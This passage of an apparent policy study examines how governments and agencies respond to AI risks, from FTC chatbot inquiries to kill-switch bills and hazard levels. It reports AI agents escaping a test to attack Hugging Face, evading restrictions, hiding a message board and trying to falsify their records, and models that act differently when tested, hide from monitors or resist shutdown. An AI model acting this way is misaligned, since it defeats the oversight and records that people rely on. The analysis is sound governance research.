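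Existing agencies have staff, expertise and a reason to care about the problem, but their powers mostly cover the people who might build the weapon, not the companies that make the models. A laboratory needs a licence to keep certain pathogens, while an AI developer does not need one to train a model with extensive knowledge of them.

### Companion chatbots and the FTC

Chatbot harm to children fell within a mandate the FTC has had since the 1930s, when Congress gave it power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A company deceives people if it misleads them about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A chatbot that encourages a 14-year-old to hurt himself fits the definition of unfairness fairly well, and if its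 maker advertises it as safe for teenagers, the company may be deceiving people too. The commission has also enforced a children's online privacy law since 2000.

The FTC could therefore act while Congress was still holding hearings. In January 2025, it referred a complaint about the chatbot in Snapchat to the Justice Department, over risks to young users. Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner, objected. The commission kept working on the problem after the presidency changed and Ferguson became chairman. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, limit that harm and make money from users' attention. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

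In 2026, the commission turned to a different kind of risk. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that the commission was investigating both companies, amid scrutiny of security incidents they had not previously disclosed. The investigation had begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 14 October, the commission sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long. It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, and planned to make senior executives testify, according to Curi's *Scoop* (2026).

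The request for marketing materials reflects the FTC's mandate. The commission has no general authority over dangerous AI, so its lawyers have to ask whether the companies misled or injured consumers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not deceive any of OpenAI's customers, but the company might have if it had advertised its testing as secure. A case on those grounds would punish the advertising and do little about the agents' behaviour. The subpoenas may still be valuable because they can force the companies to hand over records they would otherwise release on their own terms.

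Protecting children fits the mandate much better. On the day the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under existing consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

An agency can have a mandate over a problem and still choose not to act on it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has been responsible for hiring discrimination at the federal level since 1965. In early 2025, under new leadership, it took down its guidance on AI in hiring. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the commission was closing complaints based on disparate impact, so workers who bring such claims over hiring software must do so without the help of its investigators.

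### The American testing centre changes its name

The Commerce Department's testing centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a century-old laboratory that works on measurement and writes voluntary standards. Testing AI models fitted that work well. The institute never had the power to decide whether a company could release a model, a task that would have been foreign to NIST. Congress can give NIST new kinds of work, as it did in 2002 when it gave NIST legal authority to investigate why buildings collapse.

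The centre has changed its name twice, and Britain's counterpart has changed its name once.

| Date | New name | What the change added | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A team on criminal misuse, shared with the interior ministry | Bias and freedom of speech |
| June 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Checks on foreign rivals' models, and defence of American companies against foreign rules | The word "safety" |
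| Autumn 2026 | US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | The president's preferred term for AI | The words "artificial intelligence" |

The 2025 change in America was the most substantial. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and became the industry's main point of contact in government. A few months earlier, *Wired* reported, NIST had removed fairness from the goals it set for researchers who worked with the institute and told them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias". The 2026 name followed an order of 29 September in which Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

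The office's funding has hardly changed. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in its first year and up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law, under yet another name, with $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment that he then withdrew (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Both parties supported an office that tests models but has no power over the companies that make them.

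ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre's director was out within days of his appointment in April and that his successor resigned a few months later. NIST's head was running it as acting director in November. The centre had stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The American road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets binding standards, but by November the centre could only test models.

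Control was also moving to the White House. Lutnick had invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to those two men, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry. Others think the centre will gain influence and money by being closer to the president, and both could happen. Wilson would probably have seen the shift as a loss of autonomy, which this office needs more than most because its findings may embarrass the president's allies.

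Trump also created a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence leads it and that its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary. Ferguson of the FTC is a co-chair. In its first weeks, after a dispute over Anthropic's use of government systems, it announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. Curi's report calls this an industry-wide mandate. The force can move quickly because its members already run powerful departments. Homeland security's experience suggests that such coordination weakens once the crisis passes, particularly if no law obliges the members to continue.

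### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute, also founded in November 2023, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Within a few months of each other, both governments dropped the subject least connected to their security agencies.

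The institute continued to work on loss of control after it was renamed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute published an account of nineteen occasions, across ten test runs, on which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people. The institute has about eight times the budget of the American centre, but it has no statutory mandate and can test only the models that companies choose to submit.

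### Committees in Congress

Congress divides its work among committees, and each one defends its jurisdiction. LaCasse reports that the Senate held its 30 September 2026 hearing on rogue AI in the Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. The hearing took place there mainly because Josh Hawley, who wanted it, chairs that subcommittee, which is part of the Senate's homeland security committee. Members discussed how to protect federal, state and local computer systems from AI agents, which gave the hearing a plausible connection to homeland security.

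Witnesses went well beyond that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, asked Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they spend on research into controlling AI. The subcommittee has no authority to write such rules. The Judiciary Committee has jurisdiction over the federal hacking law that Hawley wants to amend, and the Commerce Committee has jurisdiction over most commercial technology.

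Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner found in a 1995 study that congressional committees use hearings not tied to any bill to claim a rival committee's subject, which sometimes prompts the rival to act. Senator Josh Hawley did something similar with chatbots in September 2025, when he heard from bereaved parents in a subcommittee on crime.

The day before the rogue-AI hearing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, ran into the same divisions from the other side. He asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats, as Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, explains. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)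 lists its main duties for developers of the most advanced models:

- Give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release.
- Put a safety plan in place.
- Disclose any safety or security incident within 30 days, or 72 hours if it puts national security in immediate danger.

Ted Cruz objected to passing the bill by consent, which would have bypassed the Commerce Committee. Cruz chairs that committee, which oversees the department where the board would have sat, while Warner is vice-chairman of the Intelligence Committee. Cruz said that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department, that he wanted a role for "independent judges", and that any federal standard had to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He also said he was working on his own bill on catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

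Cruz may have objected to protect his committee's jurisdiction, or because he has long opposed new regulators and wanted to override state AI laws. The reasons he gave don't show which mattered more, because a chairman protecting his jurisdiction would probably give the same ones. His support for the Take It Down Act fits both explanations, since his own committee handled the bill and it needed no new agency. He sponsored it, and the Senate passed it by the procedure that had failed for Warner. Prosecutors enforce its criminal part, and the FTC enforces platforms' duty to remove images.

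### Who governs AI in twenty jurisdictions

Giving responsibility for AI to existing offices, as the United States has done, is common elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen countries and the European Union, chosen to cover most regions of the world. They called these places "middle powers" because none hosts a company that trains the most advanced models, which excludes the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the primary legal texts, including laws, guidance, strategies and unpassed bills. They recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibitions, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

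They found 101 relevant documents with 382 provisions, of which only 22 percent were binding law. The documents named 144 bodies with some part in governing AI:

| Kind of body | Number |
|---|---|
| Created specifically for AI | 31 |
| Older, with a formal AI mandate added later | 84 |
| Older, with no formal AI mandate, but with work that reaches AI | 29 |

Close to four in five of the bodies existed before they received their current mandate. Most were ministries or sectoral regulators, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators. The older bodies held most of the enforcement powers. Of the 31 bodies that governments had created or proposed for AI, four had such powers, and one of those had only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

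Schwab and colleagues hypothesise that rules mostly reach the organisations that use AI, and seldom the companies that build it, because governments rely on existing institutions. Regulators find it easiest to give orders to firms they already supervise. Financial guidance is the clearest example. None of the five financial documents in the study is a statute, but four come from supervisors with power over the firms they address. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next inspection, and in the United Arab Emirates it may risk its licence.

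The sample was not random, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. The count covers only bodies that the documents name, and it records their formal powers but not their staff or budgets. It also leaves out defence and national security, where older institutions probably dominate even more.

### Borrowed reporting channels

Rules on reporting serious incidents show what existing agencies contribute and what they miss. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. Of the other ten, some created a channel for AI, while others used reporting systems built for something else. Schwab and colleagues counted eight of these existing systems, from fields such as financial crime, cyber-attacks, and breaches of personal or medical data.

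Using an existing reporting channel for AI incidents is quick, because the regulator already knows the firms and they are familiar with the form. But the channel normally keeps its original reporting triggers, so a serious AI failure may not have to be reported to anyone if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and produces no suspicious payment. South Korea has a general AI law that binds developers, yet the only AI incident channel in the study's records for the country runs through its financial supervisor, covers financial companies and is based on voluntary guidelines.

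Officials can adapt reporting requirements to cover AI, as they have in Israel and India. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that arise from deepfakes or generative AI. India's computer emergency team has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours.

Even an adapted channel for reporting cyber incidents would have dealt with only part of the Hugging Face attack, because such channels usually ask the victim to report, as Hugging Face did. OpenAI's staff had seen agents get around restrictions for weeks before the break-in, but a system designed for victims would have had no report for them to file. The study found no binding duty outside Europe for model providers to report serious incidents, and no binding duty anywhere to report near misses.

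American states, which the study excludes, have also given AI work to existing agencies. Under California's 2025 law on advanced AI, reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. New York chose its financial regulator to house a new office for advanced AI.

### Bodies built for AI

The European AI Office is the strongest counterexample. Eleven of the jurisdictions in the study have a body that evaluates AI, but only the AI Office can act on its findings. The EU's AI Act lets it supervise companies that provide general-purpose models, and these companies can face fines. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Office, though the law sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay".

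Timing helps to explain why Europe created a new body. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, with almost nothing about general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while the member states and the European Parliament were still negotiating, so they could add a chapter on such models to the existing bill. Kingdon would have called this a policy window. American legislators had no comparable bill under way.

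The Commission built the Office inside its existing department for digital policy, largely from a unit that already worked on AI, so the Office began with staff, a budget and political superiors. The Commission both regulates and promotes the European AI industry, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission once did with nuclear reactors. The study cautions that its framework draws partly on EU law, which helps Europe score well on it.

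Other purpose-built regulators are too new to judge. The Emirates set up a federal authority for AI and data with enforcement powers in June 2026, while parliament has yet to vote on Kenya's AI commissioner. Such bodies can make an entire risk their core task, including the parts that a bank supervisor or a consumer agency would consider someone else's responsibility. But they start without the long relationships that make banks answer to their supervisors, and companies have more chance to fight over the new regulators' powers while legislators are still writing them.

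## Policy tools: whether government has an instrument that fits

An agency with clear authority over AI companies would still need a practical way to use it. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Speaking Truth to Power* (1979) that a difficulty is a problem only if somebody can do something about it. For Kingdon, it was enough that people thought government should act. Wildavsky believed people understand a problem partly through its possible solutions, which show them what part of a messy situation they could change.

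Wildavsky's rule is too strict if taken literally. Americans treated cancer as a problem for government long before doctors could cure most cancers, and in 1971 Congress passed a law to expand research. If paying for research counts as doing something, as Wildavsky could argue, then almost every harm passes his test, including loss of control of AI, because government can always pay for a study. It is more useful to ask how well the available tools fit a problem, and whether they can do more than produce knowledge.

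Kingdon found that solutions often come first, and their supporters then look for problems to attach them to. Backers of public transport in American cities recommended it to relieve traffic jams, then to reduce air pollution, and in the 1970s to save oil. A bill that appears within days of an AI incident may therefore contain a remedy designed for a different harm.

### Four kinds of tool

Christopher Hood sorted the instruments of government into four kinds in *The Tools of Government* (1983), long before his book on blame:

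- Information: government sits at the centre of many networks, so it hears a great deal and can publish warnings and test results that people notice.
- Authority: government can forbid, require, license and punish.
- Money: government can pay for what it wants through grants, contracts and benefits.
- Organisation: government has its own staff, buildings and equipment, such as inspectors and laboratories.

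Hood also separated tools for finding things out from tools for changing what people do. A breath tester identifies drunk drivers, and a licence suspension bars them from driving. For loss of control, governments have mostly built tools of the first kind. The American and British centres test models but cannot order a company to change one.

### Which problems suit which tools

In "The Problem of Policy Problems" (2005), B. Guy Peters and John Hoornbeek argued that certain traits of a problem are a better guide to which tools will work than labels such as "health" or "transport". The table applies five of these traits to two AI risks.

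| Trait | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Solubility: can government settle the problem, or only manage it? | Only manage it, as with older weapons threats | Unknown, since nobody has shown how to keep control of systems much more capable than people |
| Complexity: how many causes and interests are involved? | Technically hard, but hardly anybody defends the attacker | Technically hard, and most remedies restrict powerful companies |
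| Scale: does a small effort help? | Yes, each guarded laboratory makes an attack harder | Yes for ordinary accidents, but a single careless developer might cause the worst case |
| Divisibility: can government deliver the benefit to particular people? | Mostly no, since everyone shares the protection | No, for the same reason |
| Money: can spending fix it? | Partly, through vaccines and detection | Partly, through research |

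These entries are judgements, and specialists would dispute several, especially those on scale. Many legislators would see a national law as futile if only a worldwide rule could prevent the worst case, but it could do a lot of good if most of the danger comes from ordinary carelessness.

Government spending is much better suited to job loss than to either risk in the table. Government can pay benefits to a laid-off clerk without proving that AI took her job. The United States has had unemployment insurance since the 1930s, but it helps only people who have lost a job, so it would do little for a graduate who can't find a first one.

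### Biological misuse: extending old controls

Regulators can interfere with biological misuse at several points because even an attacker with perfect instructions needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work. They can license laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, and they can restrict trade. Since 1985, a group of governments called the Australia Group has coordinated export controls on dangerous materials and the equipment for handling them. Laboratories also follow four biosafety levels, each with stricter rules than the last on things such as airflow, clothing and access.

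Someone who cannot obtain a virus may try to build one from synthetic DNA. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered by mail. Many suppliers compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. In 2024, the White House promoted this screening through federal funding rather than a law, by telling researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that do it.

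Screening of DNA orders has had serious gaps. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could rewrite toxins so that screening software often missed them. After software makers patched their products, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. In this case, people could measure how AI had weakened an existing control and then strengthen it.

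Government can also measure the misuse of chatbots with an old method. Investigators from Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, have long tested controls by posing as criminals. In 2007, they used a fake company to obtain a genuine licence for radioactive material. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) says the office reported in November 2026 that its undercover investigators had obtained usable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid from four leading chatbots. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours. Investigators cannot test loss of control this way, because the danger does not come from a person they could impersonate.

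The older controls don't cover what an AI model tells people. Kornbluh, who favours much stricter regulation, cites a Stanford biosecurity expert who told the *New York Times* that a chatbot had described how to release a superbug and identified a security lapse in a public transit system. The story is weak evidence of what novices could get from a chatbot, because an expert can draw out and recognise this kind of advice more easily. But DNA screening wouldn't stop a chatbot from giving such advice. To close this gap, Kornbluh suggests that AI companies should have to follow know-your-customer rules, as banks do.

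Lawmakers have found this area easier to legislate on. Semafor reports that Ted Cruz said the bill he is preparing with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune addresses "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", and that AI companies were already commenting on the draft. But a suitable tool is not enough. Leading DNA suppliers had screened orders voluntarily since 2009, yet in 2025 American law still did not require every supplier to do so.

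### Loss of control: measuring, limiting and checking

To protect workers from radiation, a regulator measures the dose, sets a limit and sends inspectors to check that employers respect it. A regulator trying to prevent loss of control over AI would need to do the same three things, and current methods fall short on each.

A regulator would first have to measure what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. Testers are reasonably good at measuring capability. They can give a model a hacking task and count how often it succeeds, which is roughly what OpenAI was doing in July. Inclination is harder to measure, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found that this had become more common.

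Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, suggest a way around this gap. They think the role of a model's abilities and inclinations in loss of control is too poorly understood to build policy on. They recommend instead assessing how much is at stake where a company uses the system, what resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do with them. A regulator could inspect all three today. In OpenAI's test, for example, an inspector could have asked whether the agents could reach the internet and whether they could leave messages for one another.

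Setting a limit is harder still. Stix and colleagues sort events by their severity and by how difficult they are to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, while "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is very difficult to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. They separate deviations from bounded events using the level of economic damage by which the US government identifies national-level events. This helps officials discuss events, but it cannot serve as a safety limit because they can measure the damage only after it has happened. Apollo's chart of 12 scenarios also uses arbitrary scales from 0 to 100.

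Engineers in other industries have methods for analysing hazards before an accident. The traditional ones trace an accident to a broken part and often estimate how frequently such parts break. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that an AI system can cause harm even when every part behaves as its makers intended, and therefore uses a newer method that treats an accident as a failure of control. An analyst maps who controls what and what information each controller receives, then looks for ways each link could fail. Applied to the Hugging Face attack, this method would direct attention to the leaders who handled the July outage without knowing about the agents' message board.

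The method produces a list of weak points but no number that a law could use as a limit. Barrett and colleagues also studied only a simple arrangement, leaving systems with several AI agents and systems that improve themselves for later work. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, and self-improvement is central to the scenarios that worry specialists most.

Inspectors check compliance by looking at records, and the Hugging Face agents had worked on ways to falsify theirs. An inspector would need records that the model could not alter, kept by someone other than the team whose work depends on a good result.

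### What governments have forbidden

Governments' choice of prohibitions shows how much they depend on tools they already have. In their study of AI rules in twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI:

| What the rule forbids | Number | Share in binding law |
|---|---|---|
| A use, such as manipulating people | 90 | About half |
| A capability, meaning something the system can do | 24 | One fifth |
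| An outcome, such as a particular harm | 13 | Not reported |

Testers can look for a capability before a company releases a model, but police or regulators can usually act against a use only after it has happened. None of the 127 prohibitions takes effect at a set capability threshold. Schwab and colleagues found one on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, none on offensive hacking, and a few on loss of control, most of them from the United Arab Emirates.

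Prohibitions were most common where a country already had a suitable body of law, such as criminal law or online safety rules, and least common where it had none. This supports the idea that governments act where they have a tool to adapt. However, the count probably exaggerates the gap for weapons, partly because the study left out national security rules. Making a biological weapon is also already a crime in most countries, so legislators may have seen no need to forbid making one with AI. These points explain the scarcity of prohibitions on loss of control less well, because older criminal law has no equivalent offence.

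Many of the prohibitions would be hard to enforce. In 56 percent of them, nothing indicates who would notice a violation. Among the rest, more than half rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself, and only 14 percent name an outside monitor. The strictest rules do worst, since 27 of the 39 absolute bans name no means of detection. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Under their ban, regulators would not have to decide how much self-improvement is safe, but someone would still have to detect it inside a private company.

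### Off switches

American legislators proposed the off switch, borrowed from industrial machinery, more often than any other tool in 2026. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote the simplest version, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended rule would reach search engines and medical software, and he proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would delay action.

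Paul objected to the bill's breadth as well as the lack of knowledge, and a narrower bill could have answered part of his objection. But the bill also lacked political support. Kennedy said there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans to act, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). A day before the attempt, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Congress had no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or on the rival bills from Sanders and Josh Hawley.

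The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, is narrower and much more detailed. It applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at market prices. These thresholds would exclude almost all of the medical software that worried Paul. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year through its cybersecurity agency.

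A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users or suspend particular accounts. It would report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. If the secretary of homeland security ordered a shutdown, officials would verify it through audits or on-site inspections. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the request would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day.

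The bill uses emergency powers that officials already have against dangerous products, and it uses money as a measure because money is easy to count. Its definition of loss of control is harder to apply. It covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, so officials would have to establish what goal the system was pursuing. It also covers a system that hides its actions from monitors, which someone would first have to detect.

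The timetable is also awkward, because the department would have to issue its binding rule on shutdown within 90 days of the law's passage but would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a model down. The bill also may not cover models used only internally, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because it applies only to companies that make the technology available to others.

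A critic told Computer Weekly that detection is the main obstacle, because nobody can shut down what they haven't detected. The critic also warned that an American order would not reach copies running abroad, and that criminals would try to steal or fake the shutdown command. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* adds that capable models can resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have observed models attempting all three.

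These objections mostly show that an off switch is insufficient. A working switch would still be an inexpensive safeguard against systems that do not resist shutdown, and most AI accidents so far probably involved such systems.

### Hazard levels

Under a framework from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, the government would sort models into hazard levels and require safeguards for each. Kornbluh reports that it covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The standards laboratory NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the levels. The plan was still a framework at the end of November.

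Kelly borrows from two existing systems. The Energy Department categorizes its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which staff can calculate from an inventory. Biosafety levels depend on facts about a pathogen, such as how easily it spreads, how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists. Laboratories know these facts because the pathogens have already made people ill.

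For weapons and hacking, agencies could build something similar from tests of how much a model helps an attacker. Anthropic has used its own AI safety levels, modelled loosely on biosafety levels, since 2023. In 2025 it moved a new model up a level when tests could not rule out a weapons risk, which is a sensible way to handle uncertain measurements. A level for loss of control is much harder to design, because the system being tested may behave differently during the test. Agencies could publish such a level within six months, but they probably could not learn in that time whether it separates safe models from dangerous ones.

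### Auditors and tests before release

An expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned goes further than the off-switch bills. According to Kornbluh, it recommends that AI companies prove their shutdown mechanism works and that California have the power to order a dangerous model shut down. Auditors, licensed by the state as accountants are, would oversee the largest companies continuously, much as government examiners work year-round at the largest banks. These proposals depend on having enough qualified auditors and on a successful shutdown drill predicting what would happen in an emergency.

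These were recommendations in November 2026, not law. SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and hire outside auditors. Both ideas had been available for two years, so the lack of a tool cannot explain the delay.

Other proposals would require tests before release, on the model of drug approval. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the mandatory testing programme it would create in the Energy Department. The programme would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A developer that released a covered system without taking part could face a penalty of $1 million a day.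 The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress has not passed the bill.

Officials can use a count of computing operations to choose which models to test, but not to determine which are safe. A company can also get better results from the same amount of computing as its methods improve, so the abilities of models at a fixed threshold can change over time.

As Kornbluh describes it, a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government assign the testers who examine a model before its release or before broad internal use. This would remove a weakness of the September accord, which lets companies choose their own testers. Covering internal use is valuable because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. But that model escaped during a test, and a company might say that a test is not broad use.

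Drug regulators have better test evidence and more money than testers of AI models. A drug trial gives the medicine to people similar to its future patients, and the medicine does not act differently because it is in a trial. Testers of an AI model have to predict how it will act with new tools and in situations they did not simulate. Kornbluh compares the American testing centre's budget of about $10 million with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. The comparison overstates the shortage because drug regulators deal with thousands of products, but the centre could hardly run a compulsory programme on its present funds.

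### Is the lack of tools an excuse?

Sceptics of the tools argument say governments could build an instrument for loss of control over AI if they wanted one, as they did for earlier hazards. Nuclear power is a good test of this claim because its early regulators also faced a rare catastrophe they could not measure.

In 1950, nobody could estimate how likely a reactor was to release its radioactive contents. Advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission dealt with this by keeping people away from reactors. They proposed a rule of thumb for the radius around a reactor in which the public should not live:

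distance in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)

Regulators used a formula to set a nuclear reactor's safety distance from its power, which engineers could measure. A reactor that produced one million kilowatts of heat would need 10 miles, and one with four times the output would need 20. The formula made a cautious assumption about everything else and did not include the probability of an accident. When companies wanted to build closer to cities, regulators accepted strong containment buildings in place of some of the distance. The first thorough American estimate of accident probabilities came out in 1975, when dozens of commercial reactors were already running.

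The sceptics are therefore right that a regulator can start before it has a good measure of the danger. But the commission had advantages that an AI regulator would lack. After 1946, the federal government owned the country's reactor fuel, so nobody could lawfully run a reactor without government fuel. A reactor also stays in one place, and the harm it can do falls with distance.

An AI regulator could still copy part of the approach. Even if it cannot predict what a model will do, it can limit what the model can reach, and it can send inspectors to try to break out of a company's test environment before the agents do. Stix and colleagues' proposals point in this direction. In July, OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet, but nobody outside the company had checked whether it had succeeded. Isolation is much less useful once a company sells a model, because customers buy AI agents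 to work inside their own computer systems, whereas a reactor can supply a city from 10 miles away.

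## Why some AI risks gained government action and others did not

In the United States, a person who posts a fake nude of a neighbour can go to prison, while a company that replaces its clerks with software owes them only what it owes any laid-off worker. Five factors, namely notice, cause, blame, mandate and tool, may explain such differences. Scoring every risk on all five can test whether the explanation holds generally or only for the cases that illustrate it best.

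### Scoring six risks

The comparison leaves out loss of control. Each of the other six risks gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each factor, by this rule:

| Factor | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event or indicator | The public has seen confirmed victims, or an official statistic counts the harm itself | Only tests, complaints or company announcements point to the harm | Nothing points to it |
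| Cause | One act or system plainly produces the harm | An act or system contributes, but people dispute how much | Many causes combine, and nobody can separate them in a given case |
| Blame | A known person or firm has broken a widely accepted rule | People dispute the blame, or the culprit is out of reach | Those involved did nothing most people consider wrong |
| Agency | An existing agency's mandate covers the harm | A mandate covers part of it | No mandate covers it |
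| Tool | Officials have an instrument made for this kind of harm | The instruments reach only part of it | They have none |

The scores below are the author's illustration and not a measurement. Another person applying the same rule would probably change several of them.

| Risk | Event | Cause | Blame | Agency | Tool | Total | Traction step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
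| Chatbot harm to children | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Cyber misuse | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Discrimination by algorithms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Biological and chemical misuse | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Job loss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The total is an unweighted sum, so job loss gets 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 4. The last column gives the step at which the US federal government stood in early December 2026, counting action that names AI or applies an older law to a company's AI product. Sexual deepfakes are at 5 because of the conviction under the Take It Down Act. Chatbot harm is at 4 because the Federal Trade Commission has used its legal powers on chatbot makers, and discrimination is at 4 because a federal court is applying employment law to Workday's software. Companies have made promises on biological and cyber misuse. On job loss, officials have mostly just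 talked, although a 2025 White House plan told the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and work, which might justify a 2.

The six risks form 15 pairs. In ten of them, the risk with the higher total also has the higher traction. Four pairs are tied on one measure or the other. In the remaining pair, cyber misuse has a higher total than discrimination but lower traction.

The most disputable score is the 2 for discrimination under "agency". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission still has its mandate, but it is closing complaints based on disparate impact, and a critic could say that an agency which turns cases away does not own the problem. Changing that score to 0 cuts discrimination's total from 7 to 5, which moves it from joint fourth to fifth, below biological misuse, and raises the number of pairs in the wrong order to two. The rank of job loss is much harder to change,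 because job loss would need three more points just to tie for fourth place.

Some choices in the rule matter as much as the scores. The rule excludes prosecutions of hackers who happened to use AI. Counting them would raise cyber misuse to 5 and remove the one mismatch, so a scorer who already knows the answers could easily improve the fit this way. The agency column does not distinguish the risks, because all six score 2.

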